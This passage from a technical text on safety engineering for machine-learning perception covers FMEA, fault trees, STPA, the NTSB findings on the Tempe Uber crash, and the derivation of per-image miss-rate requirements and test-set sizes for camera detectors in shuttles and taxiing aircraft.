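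The authors, who work at Bosch, argue that engineers cannot simply correct the wrong output, because different weaknesses can produce the same one and need different remedies. The single row for a missed pedestrian therefore has to become several:

| Triggering condition | Weakness behind it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A person crosses in a wheelchair | The training data contains few wheelchair users | Collect more examples and measure the miss rate for this group separately |
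| A workshop fits a different model of camera | The detector learned from images with other colours and noise | Retrain and retest with the new camera |
| Low sun flickers through trees | Small changes in the image cause large changes in the output | Train on such sequences, or add a sensor that glare does not affect |
| A new kind of electric scooter appears in town | The street has changed since training | Watch for unfamiliar objects and update the detector |

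The column also gives the test team something to reproduce. They can set up "wheelchair user crossing from the left in low sun" on the test track, but "misses a pedestrian" is too vague.

### A catalogue of deep-learning weaknesses

The integrator still needs a way to find the weaknesses in the middle column. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen "safety concerns" for perception networks, in four groups.

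The first group concerns the open world. Nobody can fully specify the operating conditions, any dataset leaves parts of them out, and the world changes after training. The second concerns data: nearly identical images appear in both the training and test sets, labels are wrong, some groups are underrepresented, or the data comes from sensors the vehicle won't use or regions it won't operate in.

The third group concerns the networks. Choices made during training can have side effects, confidence scores are unreliable, small changes in the input can change the output, and engineers cannot follow how the network reaches a result. The last group concerns evaluation. The trained network may not do what its developers intended, average scores give a distant pedestrian the same weight as one directly ahead, and the data contain too few rare cases to test them properly.

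Abrecht and colleagues define each concern as a source of weaknesses in the network, but some concerns mainly hide weaknesses that already exist. For example, nearly identical images in the training and test sets can make the miss rate in supplier A's report too low, even though they may not cause the detector to miss anyone. This affects how far the integrator can trust the report, and the remedy is a new test set rather than a new detector.

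The catalogue leaves out remedies because they depend on the system. It covers perception networks trained mainly on labelled data, so agents built from language models need their own failure lists.

### Failures in making the model

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, analyse the production of a model instead of the model in operation. They work for Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Manufacturers have long used a "process FMEA" to ask what can go wrong at each step of a production line, and the authors treat machine learning as a production line with eleven steps:

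1. Collect requests for data.
2. Collect the data.
3. Import it.
4. Validate it.
5. Prepare it for training.
6. Train the model.
7. Tune it.
8. Analyse its performance.
9. Deploy it.
10. Validate it on unseen data.
11. Analyse feedback from its use.

For each step, they list possible failures and matching good practice. A slow data request, for instance, can lead to training data from the wrong season, so the request should state when the team needs to record. At the validation step, a test set that is not independent of the training data can make the model look more reliable than it is. They also provide a template with many entries already filled in.

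In some of those entries, the remedy doesn't fit the failure well. For inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of the quantities a model learns from), the suggested remedy is to document all transformations. Documentation may help someone find the mistake later, but it does not correct it. The entry is also of limited use for a camera detector, because a deep network learns most of its features itself. The paper presents its method as one part of a wider safety case and leaves a worked demonstration to a later publication.

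The shuttle's integrator cannot do this analysis because supplier A keeps its training process private. It can ask supplier A to do the analysis and share the results under the contract.

The methods find different problems. Suppose that supplier A asked for winter images in January and received them in April. An engineer using the ML FMEA can identify the late delivery, the step where it happened and who was responsible. An engineer using the catalogue can identify the resulting gap in the data and question whether the test set is independent. Only the product FMEA, which includes speeds and distances, would reveal that a person in a dark winter coat at 7.5 m is too close for the shuttle to stop. An analyst working only from the product table would probably write "missed pedestrian" and never learn about the delivery. The guidewords might prompt the same analyst to add the case of a pedestrian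 who appears in only every third image.

### Ranking the rows

A full table can have hundreds of rows, so teams rank them. They usually score each row for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Schmitt and colleagues adopt this number unchanged for machine learning.

Multiplying the scores causes trouble even for ordinary parts. Suppose the integrator gives a missed pedestrian 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, a product of 100. Needless braking for a plastic bag gets 4, 9 and 3, a product of 108, so it ranks above the missed pedestrian. The scores only express an order, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4.

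For a learned component, the occurrence score has no stable value either. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 100 in low sun. If low sun affects 1% of encounters over the year, the overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002,

or two in 10,000. In a winter month when low sun affects 20% of encounters, it is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021,

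about ten times as high, although the detector has not changed.

Patel and Jung measured shifts of this kind by running a lidar detector on two public collections of recorded drives, KITTI and nuScenes. They calculated the share of its reported cars that were false or badly placed. In KITTI, this share rose from 34% for nearby detections to 76% for distant ones. In nuScenes, it rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain. The figures exclude missed cars, and the rain recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic. They still show that one occurrence score cannot describe a detector in all conditions.

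Measuring a separate rate for each condition takes a lot of data. Images from the same drive resemble one another, so Patel and Jung also counted each continuous recording as one sample. A team needs at least about 300 independent recordings from a condition, all free of wrong detections, to show that the share of wrong detections in that condition is below 1%. Patel and Jung had 9 to 12 rain recordings in each part of their data, too few to decide whether the detector met any of their target limits. VDA likewise finds no statistically sound failure probabilities for software functions in general.

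The detection score has a similar weakness. In a design FMEA, it usually rates how likely the team's tests are to find the problem before release. If the test set contains no images with low sun, the tests cannot find a failure that occurs only in low sun, even if they are otherwise thorough. A variant of FMEA for monitoring and system response instead rates what the vehicle detects on the road.

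The integrator can instead sort the rows by severity and replace the occurrence score with two entries for each triggering condition, one for how often the shuttle meets it and one for how often the detector fails in it. An unmeasured rate should be entered as "unknown", and a severe row with an unknown rate should stay near the top until someone measures it.

### How to recognise a poor list

An integrator in a hurry might produce this:

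| Module | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Fails | Hardware, software or environment | Loss of function | Self-test |
| Radar | Fails | Hardware, software or environment | Loss of function | Self-test |
| Brake unit | Fails | Hardware, software or environment | Loss of function | Self-test |

The table treats each module as either working or failed, so it leaves out partial failures such as a camera whose range has halved. It also leaves out silent failures, on the assumption that a self-test catches everything. The causes are the same in every row, so swapping "radar" and "brake unit" would make no difference. An assessor can try this swap on any FMEA, and if the rows still make sense, their author has not analysed the modules.

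Copied entries also appear in more careful work. In Molloy and McDermid's lane-keeping tables, every row for the camera lists "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, and an engineer cannot tell from that phrase what to fix. Their emergency braking table also reverses two effects. It lists braking too early when the reported distance to the vehicle ahead is too long, and braking too late when it is too short, but a car that overestimates the distance would brake too late. The same effects are correct in the rows on relative speed, which suggests that Molloy and McDermid copied them from there.

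Even a well-made list covers only the states its authors knew about, a limit that VDA considers especially important for software. During trials, the integrator should therefore compare every unexpected stop and near miss with the table, and add a row for any event that no existing row describes.

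## Tracing module failures to accidents

Each row of the FMEA table gives the effect of one failure. The row for a missed pedestrian could not be completed because the effect depends on whether the radar reports the same person. To work out how failures combine, the integrator draws a fault tree that starts from the event to be prevented, in which the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian in its path.

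Suppose supplier B now guarantees that the radar detects people, and the planner brakes if either sensor reports someone. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one encounter with a pedestrian in the path.

- The shuttle does not brake (OR gate)
  - The brake unit has a fault: 10⁻⁷
  - The planner has a fault: 10⁻⁶
  - Neither sensor reports the pedestrian (AND gate)
    - The camera detector misses the pedestrian: 10⁻³
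    - The radar misses the pedestrian: 10⁻³

Any one branch under the OR gate is enough, while the AND gate requires both sensors to miss. If they fail independently, the probability of that is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, and the total is

P = 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one encounter in 476,000. The total depends heavily on the independence assumption, since darkness or rain can affect both sensors.

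### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a group of events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. "The camera misses and the brake unit fails" is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the brake fault is enough by itself. The shuttle's tree has three minimal cut sets:

- brake fault;
- planner fault;
- camera miss and radar miss.

A minimal cut set with only one event is a single-point failure. Kölbl and Leue explain in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO 26262 distinguishes these from multiple-point failures. The shuttle has two single points of failure, the planner and the brake unit, and they remain so even if all the probabilities are wrong.

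The cut sets also help the integrator decide where to spend money. A lidar that independently misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would reduce the sensor branch to 10⁻⁹ and the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. A fourth sensor would then barely lower the total, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the planner.

The gates depend on design decisions that the sensor suppliers don't see. Suppose the planning team wants the shuttle to stop braking for plastic bags, so it makes the planner wait until both sensors report a pedestrian. A miss by either sensor is then enough to keep the shuttle from braking, so the AND gate becomes an OR gate. The total rises to about 2 × 10⁻³, nearly a thousand times as high, even though both suppliers' test reports are still correct.

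The choice of top event also determines which failures the tree covers. This tree leaves out the glare case from the FMEA, in which the shuttle brakes too late. To include it, the integrator has to change the top event to "the shuttle does not stop before reaching the pedestrian" and add late reports as causes.

An analyst can get the branches of a fault tree from the guideword search. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how a team did this for an underwater vehicle with a learned component. The team turned the results of a HAZOP into chains of events, and each chain became one path in the tree.

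### Finding numbers for the tree

All the probabilities in the tree have to refer to the same thing, here one encounter, but Supplier C probably states a rate per hour. If dangerous brake faults arise at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the shuttle tests its brakes every hour, a fault lasts half an hour on average before a test finds it. The chance that a fault is present at a random encounter is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.5 = 10⁻⁷.

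Published failure figures for sensors are a poor substitute for the supplier's own. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) recommend starting with component failure probabilities to find a system's weak points, but they found little reliable data. One earlier fault tree for automated vehicles took its radar value from a 1954 publication and its camera and lidar values from a source where they were described as arbitrary.

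Richter and colleagues also derive their own failure rate from a test in which a camera and lidar system detected pedestrians with 99.16% accuracy over 8,000 images, or 267 seconds. They convert this to 0.114 failures per hour, which treats 99.16% as the chance of getting through all 267 seconds without a failure. But accuracy normally means the share of results that are correct. If the test measured accuracy per image, the system got about 67 images wrong, a rate of about 900 per hour, roughly 8,000 times their figure.

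### Trees that suppliers deliver in pieces

The integrator doesn't know enough about the inside of the detector or the brake unit to draw the whole tree alone. With component fault trees, each supplier draws the part for its own module. Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021), in *PANORover*, describe what a piece contains: failures that arrive at the module's inputs, failures that start inside it, failures that leave through its outputs, and the gates that connect them. For the shuttle, simplified pieces could look like this:

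| Module | Arrives at the input | Starts inside | Leaves through the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector (supplier A) | Dirt on the lens hides the pedestrian | Detector misses the pedestrian | Pedestrian missing from the camera report |
| Radar (supplier B) | Another radar interferes | Amplifier loses gain | Pedestrian missing from the radar report |
| Planner (integrator) | Pedestrian missing from both reports | Planner fault | No braking command |
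| Brake unit (supplier C) | No braking command | Brake fault | No braking |

The integrator joins the modules' pieces of the fault tree where the modules exchange signals, and the result has the same logic as an ordinary fault tree. Supplier A can keep its source code private because it only has to describe how failures enter its module, start inside it and leave it.

Joining the pieces also checks the contracts. If supplier A lists "pedestrian reported late" as an output failure and the planner's piece has no matching input, nobody has analysed what the planner does with a late report.

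Hoefig, Joanni and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reliability and Safety*, compared component fault trees with classic ones on two anonymised industrial systems. They describe benefits and drawbacks of both, but say they need more case studies before making empirical claims.

### Adding deficiencies and triggering conditions

*Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) extends component fault trees to cases where nothing is broken. A "deficiency" in these trees is a weakness together with the condition that triggers it, such as too few wheelchair users in the training data and a wheelchair user in the shuttle's path. The paper also adds "measures", the safeguards against a failure or deficiency, so the analyst can look for cut sets that have no safeguard.

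In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle that Siemens built as a demonstrator. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance, a neural network looks for pedestrians in camera images, and another component combines the results. He analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, using a separate part of the tree for each component from the actuators back to the sensors. He concluded that the method was feasible. Different experts could write the parts at different levels of detail, and a team could reuse them in other projects.

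This evidence is modest because it comes from one toy vehicle and the method's own developer. Zeller doesn't report how much work reuse saved or give an example of a piece reused in another project. However, engineers in a German project on driverless regional trains applied the method itself to a learned obstacle detector.

The analysis used no probabilities, because Zeller had no way yet to quantify a deficiency. He suggests Bayesian networks, which can represent how one probability depends on another. Even with a number for each deficiency, reuse would be limited, because the contribution to the tree depends on the route, as the overall miss rate did with low sun. Suppose the detector misses one wheelchair user in 20. On a route where one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, this deficiency contributes

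1/500 × 1/20 = 10⁻⁴

to the camera's miss rate, a tenth of the 10⁻³ in the shuttle's tree. Near a hospital the share might be one in 50, and the contribution would be 10⁻³, which uses up the whole amount. Supplier A can deliver the same piece of tree to both customers, but each has to find out who crosses its own roads.

### The Tempe crash as an interaction between modules

No part broke in the Tempe crash. Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, according to the NTSB, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. The investigators reconstructed what the software did next:

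| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Vehicle, then several changes between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
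| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering no longer possible; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the backup driver and plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid say it identified her 1.2 seconds before impact, but at that moment it labeled her a "bicycle".

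By then about 22 m remained. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 27 m to stop from 19.3 m/s, even with no delay. Uber had also designed the software to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the software was to check the hazard and the backup driver could take over, but she got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software was to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software planned a gradual slowdown instead of reducing the impact as much as possible. The car, which had already begun to slow for a planned right turn, hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

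Volvo's own emergency braking might have made up for this. Uber and Volvo said it could not run alongside Uber's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB also cites a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research in which a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

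Uber had a reason for each decision, but together they left the driver as the only working backup, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Not every module worked correctly, since perception mislabelled a pedestrian, but the second without braking and the disabled Volvo system were both part of Uber's design.

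After the crash, Uber mostly changed how the modules worked together. The software kept an object's movement history when its label changed and no longer held back braking in an emergency. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies also agreed on which system's braking command would take priority in a given situation. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

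A fault tree of the assembled car could have exposed part of the problem. Failures of Uber's software, Volvo's emergency braking and the backup driver would be the inputs to one AND gate. With Volvo's system switched off, its failure has a probability of 1, so the cut set shrinks from three events to two. The lost movement history is harder to include, because ordinary gates don't represent the order or timing of events. Kölbl and Leue's tool searches a model of a system's normal and faulty behaviour for ordered sequences of events that lead to a hazard, and draws them as a fault tree. They leave out the behaviour of neural networks, so an analyst would still have to add the changing labels to the model by hand.

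### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts from control instead of failure. The analyst works in four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
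3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or keep it active too long.
4. Ask why a controller might do this, and write a constraint that prevents it.

One command to examine for the shuttle is "drive on", which company D's staff send when the planner has stopped for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.

| The command is | What could happen | Constraint |
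|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The shuttle blocks the hospital's ambulance entrance | The planner never chooses to wait in front of the entrance |
| Given when unsafe | A child stands in front of the shuttle, below the camera's view | A short-range sensor confirms that the space is empty |
| Given too late | The road was clear in the image, but someone has stepped out since | The planner checks the path again, and any new person overrides the command |
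| Active too long | The planner drives past the bag and then ignores the next object | The command applies to one object only |

The accident in the third row can happen without any fault. Suppose the image arrives after 0.8 s, the staff member decides in 1.5 s and the command takes another 0.2 s to arrive. In those 2.5 s, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 m, enough to get from the pavement into the shuttle's path. The network met its specification, the staff member judged the image correctly, and the planner carried out the command.

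Step 4 also reveals a weakness in the constraint, which works only if the planner can tell a new person from the bag it has permission to pass. If the tracker confuses the two, the planner applies that permission to the person and the shuttle keeps driving.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so the integrator cannot use it to decide which of two unsafe commands is more likely. It also depends on the control diagram, so an analyst who forgets that D's staff can move the shuttle will never examine "drive on".

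### Choosing between the methods

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that component analysis cannot establish safety, because safety emerges from the interaction of technology, people and organisations, and accidents can happen when no component has failed. They say good test results for a model are necessary but are weak evidence that the system around it is safe. They also warn that multiplying small failure probabilities, especially the manufacturer's own estimates, gives a false sense of control. In one of their examples, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, but the subsystem worked differently in important ways on the airliner and contributed to fatal crashes.

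Researchers who write safety cases for learned components accept part of this. *Transfer Assurance* (2023) describes a method for showing that a component is safe in one particular autonomous system, a much narrower claim than that it is safe in general.

The criticism applies more strongly to the 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ figure, which depends on four supplied numbers and an untested assumption of independence, than to the fault tree itself. A fault tree of the assembled shuttle is already an analysis of the system, and its cut sets need no probabilities. They identify the planner and the brake unit as single points of failure and show that suppliers A and B share responsibility for one branch. STPA cannot show this as directly.

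The integrator should therefore start with STPA as soon as it is clear who can command the shuttle, before the suppliers' designs are fixed. It should repeat the analysis whenever control changes, for example when someone adds a remote command, removes the driver or switches off a function. Fault trees become useful once there is a design with backups to check. The integrator should include failure rates in them only where someone has measured those rates in conditions like the shuttle's.

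The results of STPA should also go into the tree. The shuttle's original tree doesn't include company D. If "drive on" can override the planner's response to a pedestrian, an unsafe command is a fourth minimal cut set and another single point of failure. At one such command per million encounters, it would raise the total from 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

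## Turning a safety target into a requirement on a learned component

The shuttle's fault tree allows the camera detector to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. Supplier A cannot test against that figure directly, because its test results are per image, and one encounter produces several images of the same person. The integrator therefore has to work out how often the detector may miss a pedestrian in a single image. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) makes this part of the system's safety assessment, which must determine concretely how the component's output can contribute to a hazard. Engineers following the guidance also record why they accept the remaining risk, for instance by comparing it with that of an existing system.

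*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a requirement on an aircraft's learned component from a safety target. Pai found that current aviation guidance does not explain how to do this.

### The runway-sign example

A forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft sends images to a neural network that looks for "no entry" signs, which mark areas such as one-way taxiways. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the pilots. The pilots also watch for signs, so a missing warning matters mainly when they are distracted.

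Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) did the first safety assessment of this system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They rated a malfunction of the warning as "minor", a class of failure that aviation guidance permits up to once in 1,000 flight hours. In their fault tree, they allotted the network component 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. They assumed two signs on an average flight, so they halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai applies the same number to one taxi operation with a sign in view.

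Pai also corrects the tree, because a warning can fail to appear even while every unit is running. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning only as a loss of the warning function.

The system has to find the sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's 3 s reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The network has to detect signs from 85 m, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 s, for detection. In that time the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, consecutive or not.

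### Why a fixed network can have a failure probability

Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, they require a stricter development process where an error would do more harm. A trained network that no longer learns is like ordinary software in that it always gives the same answer for the same image.

But the images vary. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the combined probability of all the images it gets wrong:

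P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every image x that the network gets wrong.

Suppose the sun is directly behind the sign in 2% of images, and the network misses the sign in all of them. In another 8%, something partly hides the sign, and the network misses it in half of those. If the network finds the sign in all the remaining images, its failure probability is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.06, although nothing in the network is random. Like the shuttle detector's miss rate in low sun, this figure changes with the mix of images.

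With this definition, Pai can put the network's errors into a fault tree alongside hardware failures. The definition answers Khlaaf's objection that software fails systematically rather than at random, but the answer holds only for a stated mix of images.

### The limit for one image

The system misses a sign when the network misses it in at least 7 of the 12 images. Pai assumes that each image has the same miss probability p and that the images fail independently. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

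P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

Here i is the number of missed images, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Seven misses can occur in 792 ways, so with p = 0.1 they contribute 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add little, and the total is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. (Two of Pai's printed formulas have n − 1 in the last exponent where n − i is meant, but the results fit the correct form.)

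The total reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, which is the highest miss rate the formula permits. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network has to find the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one. The margin is useful because the total rises steeply with p, and at p = 0.2 it is about 3.9 × 10⁻³, nearly 80 times as high as at 0.1.

The limit also depends on the confirmation rule. The network could miss the sign in about 17% of images if the system needed only 5 detections, and in about 8% if it needed 7. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 detections and, using a different approximation, permitted a miss rate of 19%. By the binomial formula, a system with that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

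Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of missed images in a set of 12 to 0.187, which allows two misses. This is too strict as a limit for every set, because a network that just meets the 0.1 requirement misses three or more images in about 11% of sets, and the confirmation rule allows six misses. Exceeding the limit could still serve as an early sign of trouble.

### The size of the test set

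A network that misses 10% of test images may miss more in use. To limit this error, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples, it states that

P(measured and true miss rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Pai wants this probability to be at most 0.001, and sets ε to half the distance between the limit and the requirement, 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 samples.

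If the network misses the sign in 10% of that many images, its true miss rate is very probably no higher than 11.2%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more data than most cases need. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would reduce the number of images needed to about 6,800 for a miss rate near 10%.

Both numbers refer to independent samples, but images from one approach to a sign are not independent. A collection of 26,393 images in runs of 12 covers only about 2,200 approaches. To be safe, the team would take one image from each of 26,393 approaches, spread over many signs and weather conditions.

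### When successive images fail together

The 12 images are about a tenth of a second apart, and the aircraft moves 1.5 m from one image to the next. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides the sign in the next one too. In the table, the miss rate stays at 0.1 per image, and only the dependence between misses varies.

| How the images fail | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
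|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| In identical pairs | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | More than 6 times |
| All twelve together | 0.1 | 500 times |

With identical pairs, the system really has only six looks at the sign, and it misses the sign when at least four pairs fail:

15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻³.

A very low miss rate per image may not be enough to meet the target if the misses are concentrated on a few signs. For example, a network might miss one sign in every 1,000 in all of its images, perhaps because the paint has faded, and find all the others in every image. Its miss rate per image would be 0.001, a hundred times better than Pai's requirement, but it would still miss one sign in 1,000, five times the target.

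The independence assumption looks even less plausible when a rule counts long runs of misses. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the car crashes after 14 missed images in a row. If the car missed each image independently with probability 0.1, the probability of that run would be 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small for any test to support.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats correlation between observations as the main technical difficulty in limiting failed detections. Its method can reserve part of the permitted risk for situations where the perception system cannot detect hazards at all, and it adds a margin for correlation over time. An engineer could divide the runway target in the same way, allowing 10⁻⁴ for signs the network never finds and 10⁻⁴ for scattered misses. If the scattered misses are independent, their limit falls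 only from 0.124 to about 0.111 per image. But now no more than one sign in 10,000 may be one the network never finds, and the team has to look for such signs.

### How far Pai's defence holds

Pai concedes that the images are correlated but argues that the binomial model only sets the requirements. To verify them, the team must test the component on real sequences of dependent images against every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

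If the team tests whole approaches and counts the missed signs, a wrong assumption in the binomial model does not make the aircraft less safe, because the test does not rely on that assumption. A network that fails on images in pairs could pass the test for single images, but testing enough whole approaches would reveal the paired failures.

Pai's further claim that the requirements meet the target "by construction" and represent a tolerable worst case does not hold. The construction relies on the independence assumption, and the table shows networks that satisfy the 0.1 requirement but fall far short of the target. The requirement is still useful for screening. Since clustered misses generally make matters worse at these rates, a network that misses far more than 12.4% of images is probably not worth testing further. A network that misses fewer than 10% still needs the longer test.

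That test requires about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. Even if the images did fail independently and the true miss rate were 5 × 10⁻⁵, the system would have slightly less than an even chance of passing.

An airline fleet could record 15,000 approaches, and the team could replay the recordings for each new version of the network, because a warning does not change what the camera recorded before it. A target a thousand times stricter would require 15 million approaches. Pai's defence therefore works for modest targets. European aviation guidance is also limited to such targets, because it does not yet accept AI systems whose failure would have hazardous or catastrophic effects, as Dalla Corte notes in *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026).

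### Limits that do not depend on independence

An analyst who does not know how the images depend on each other can calculate a best and a worst case. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car that drives at a constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. Its perception system repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold. The car hits the object only if every estimate is too long until it is too late to stop.

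For the worst case, they assume that all the estimates fail together whenever the most reliable one fails. The probability of a collision is then at most the failure probability of that one estimate. In their example, the target is less than one collision in 100,000 km. If there is less than one object per 100 km, and the most reliable estimate fails less than once in 1,000 approaches, the car meets the target:

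0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per km.

This is a sufficient condition, because a perception system that meets it is good enough however its errors depend on each other.

They also derive a necessary condition for safety, to show when a car is unsafe. They assume independent errors, the most favourable case they consider realistic, and give the car one extra estimate. If the car is certain to get k estimates, and each estimate fails with a probability of at least p, the car hits the object with a probability of at least pᵏ⁺¹. If even this minimum is too high, the team cannot blame the result on pessimistic assumptions.

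The shuttle's integrator can use both conditions. The shuttle has 3 m to spare at 8 m/s, so a detector that processes ten images a second gets at least three images of a pedestrian before the shuttle has to act, and sometimes four. If the planner reacts to a single report, the permitted 10⁻³ misses per encounter lead to two limits:

- In the worst case, the detector may miss the pedestrian with a probability of at most 0.001 in the most reliable of the three images.
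- In the best case, p⁴ has to be at most 10⁻³, so p may be as high as 0.18.

The integrator can reject a detector that misses more than 18% of pedestrians in every image position, and accept one that meets the 0.001 limit. For a detector between these limits, the integrator has to test whole encounters to find out how the misses cluster.

The runway sign has a similar worst case. The system misses a sign only when at least 7 of its 12 images are missed, and a set of 12 contains 12p missed images on average, so the system can miss at most 12p/7 of the signs. To keep this below 2 × 10⁻⁴ without any assumption about dependence, p has to stay below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousandth of Pai's 0.124.

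Vaicenavicius and colleagues also calculate how much data their approach needs. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, they set limits of one object per 1,000 km and one failed detection per 1,000 objects. If the true values are half these limits, 15,922 approaches to an object and about 26,500 km of observed road give each of the two tests an 80% chance of success, with 90% confidence in the combined result. With road driving alone, they would need about 2.3 million km without a collision for the same confidence.

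The saving depends on where the 15,922 objects come from. With one object every 2,000 km, a car would have to drive 32 million km to encounter them all on the road. To avoid that, the team has to place objects on a test track and show that they resemble those found on real roads.

### False alarms and changing conditions

The simplified model of Vaicenavicius and colleagues treats false alarms as harmless, so the car could meet its target however often it braked unnecessarily. They acknowledge that on a real road another vehicle could run into it. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The fault tree allots 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs and false confirmations together, but Pai assigns all of it to missed signs.

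False alarms have far more opportunities to occur than misses, because nearly all of the 500 windows of 1.2 s in ten minutes of taxiing contain no sign. If the system gave a false warning in one window out of 10,000, the pilots would get one about every 20 taxi operations and might stop taking the warnings seriously.

The rule of 6 detections in 12 images filters out brief errors but not persistent ones. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes a network for spotting other aircraft that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. A traffic cone could cause the same error in all 12 images.

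A requirement that limits only misses also encourages the supplier to make the detector oversensitive. *TRIM* (2026) gives figures for the trade-off between misses and false alarms in a monitor for a 3D object detector. When the monitor had to catch 50% of the relevant cases, its false-alarm rate was 24%, and when it had to catch 95%, the rate was 76%. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, has separate requirements for missed pedestrians and for "ghost braking". The shuttle's contract also needs both, for example a limit on needless stops per hour as well as a limit on the miss rate.

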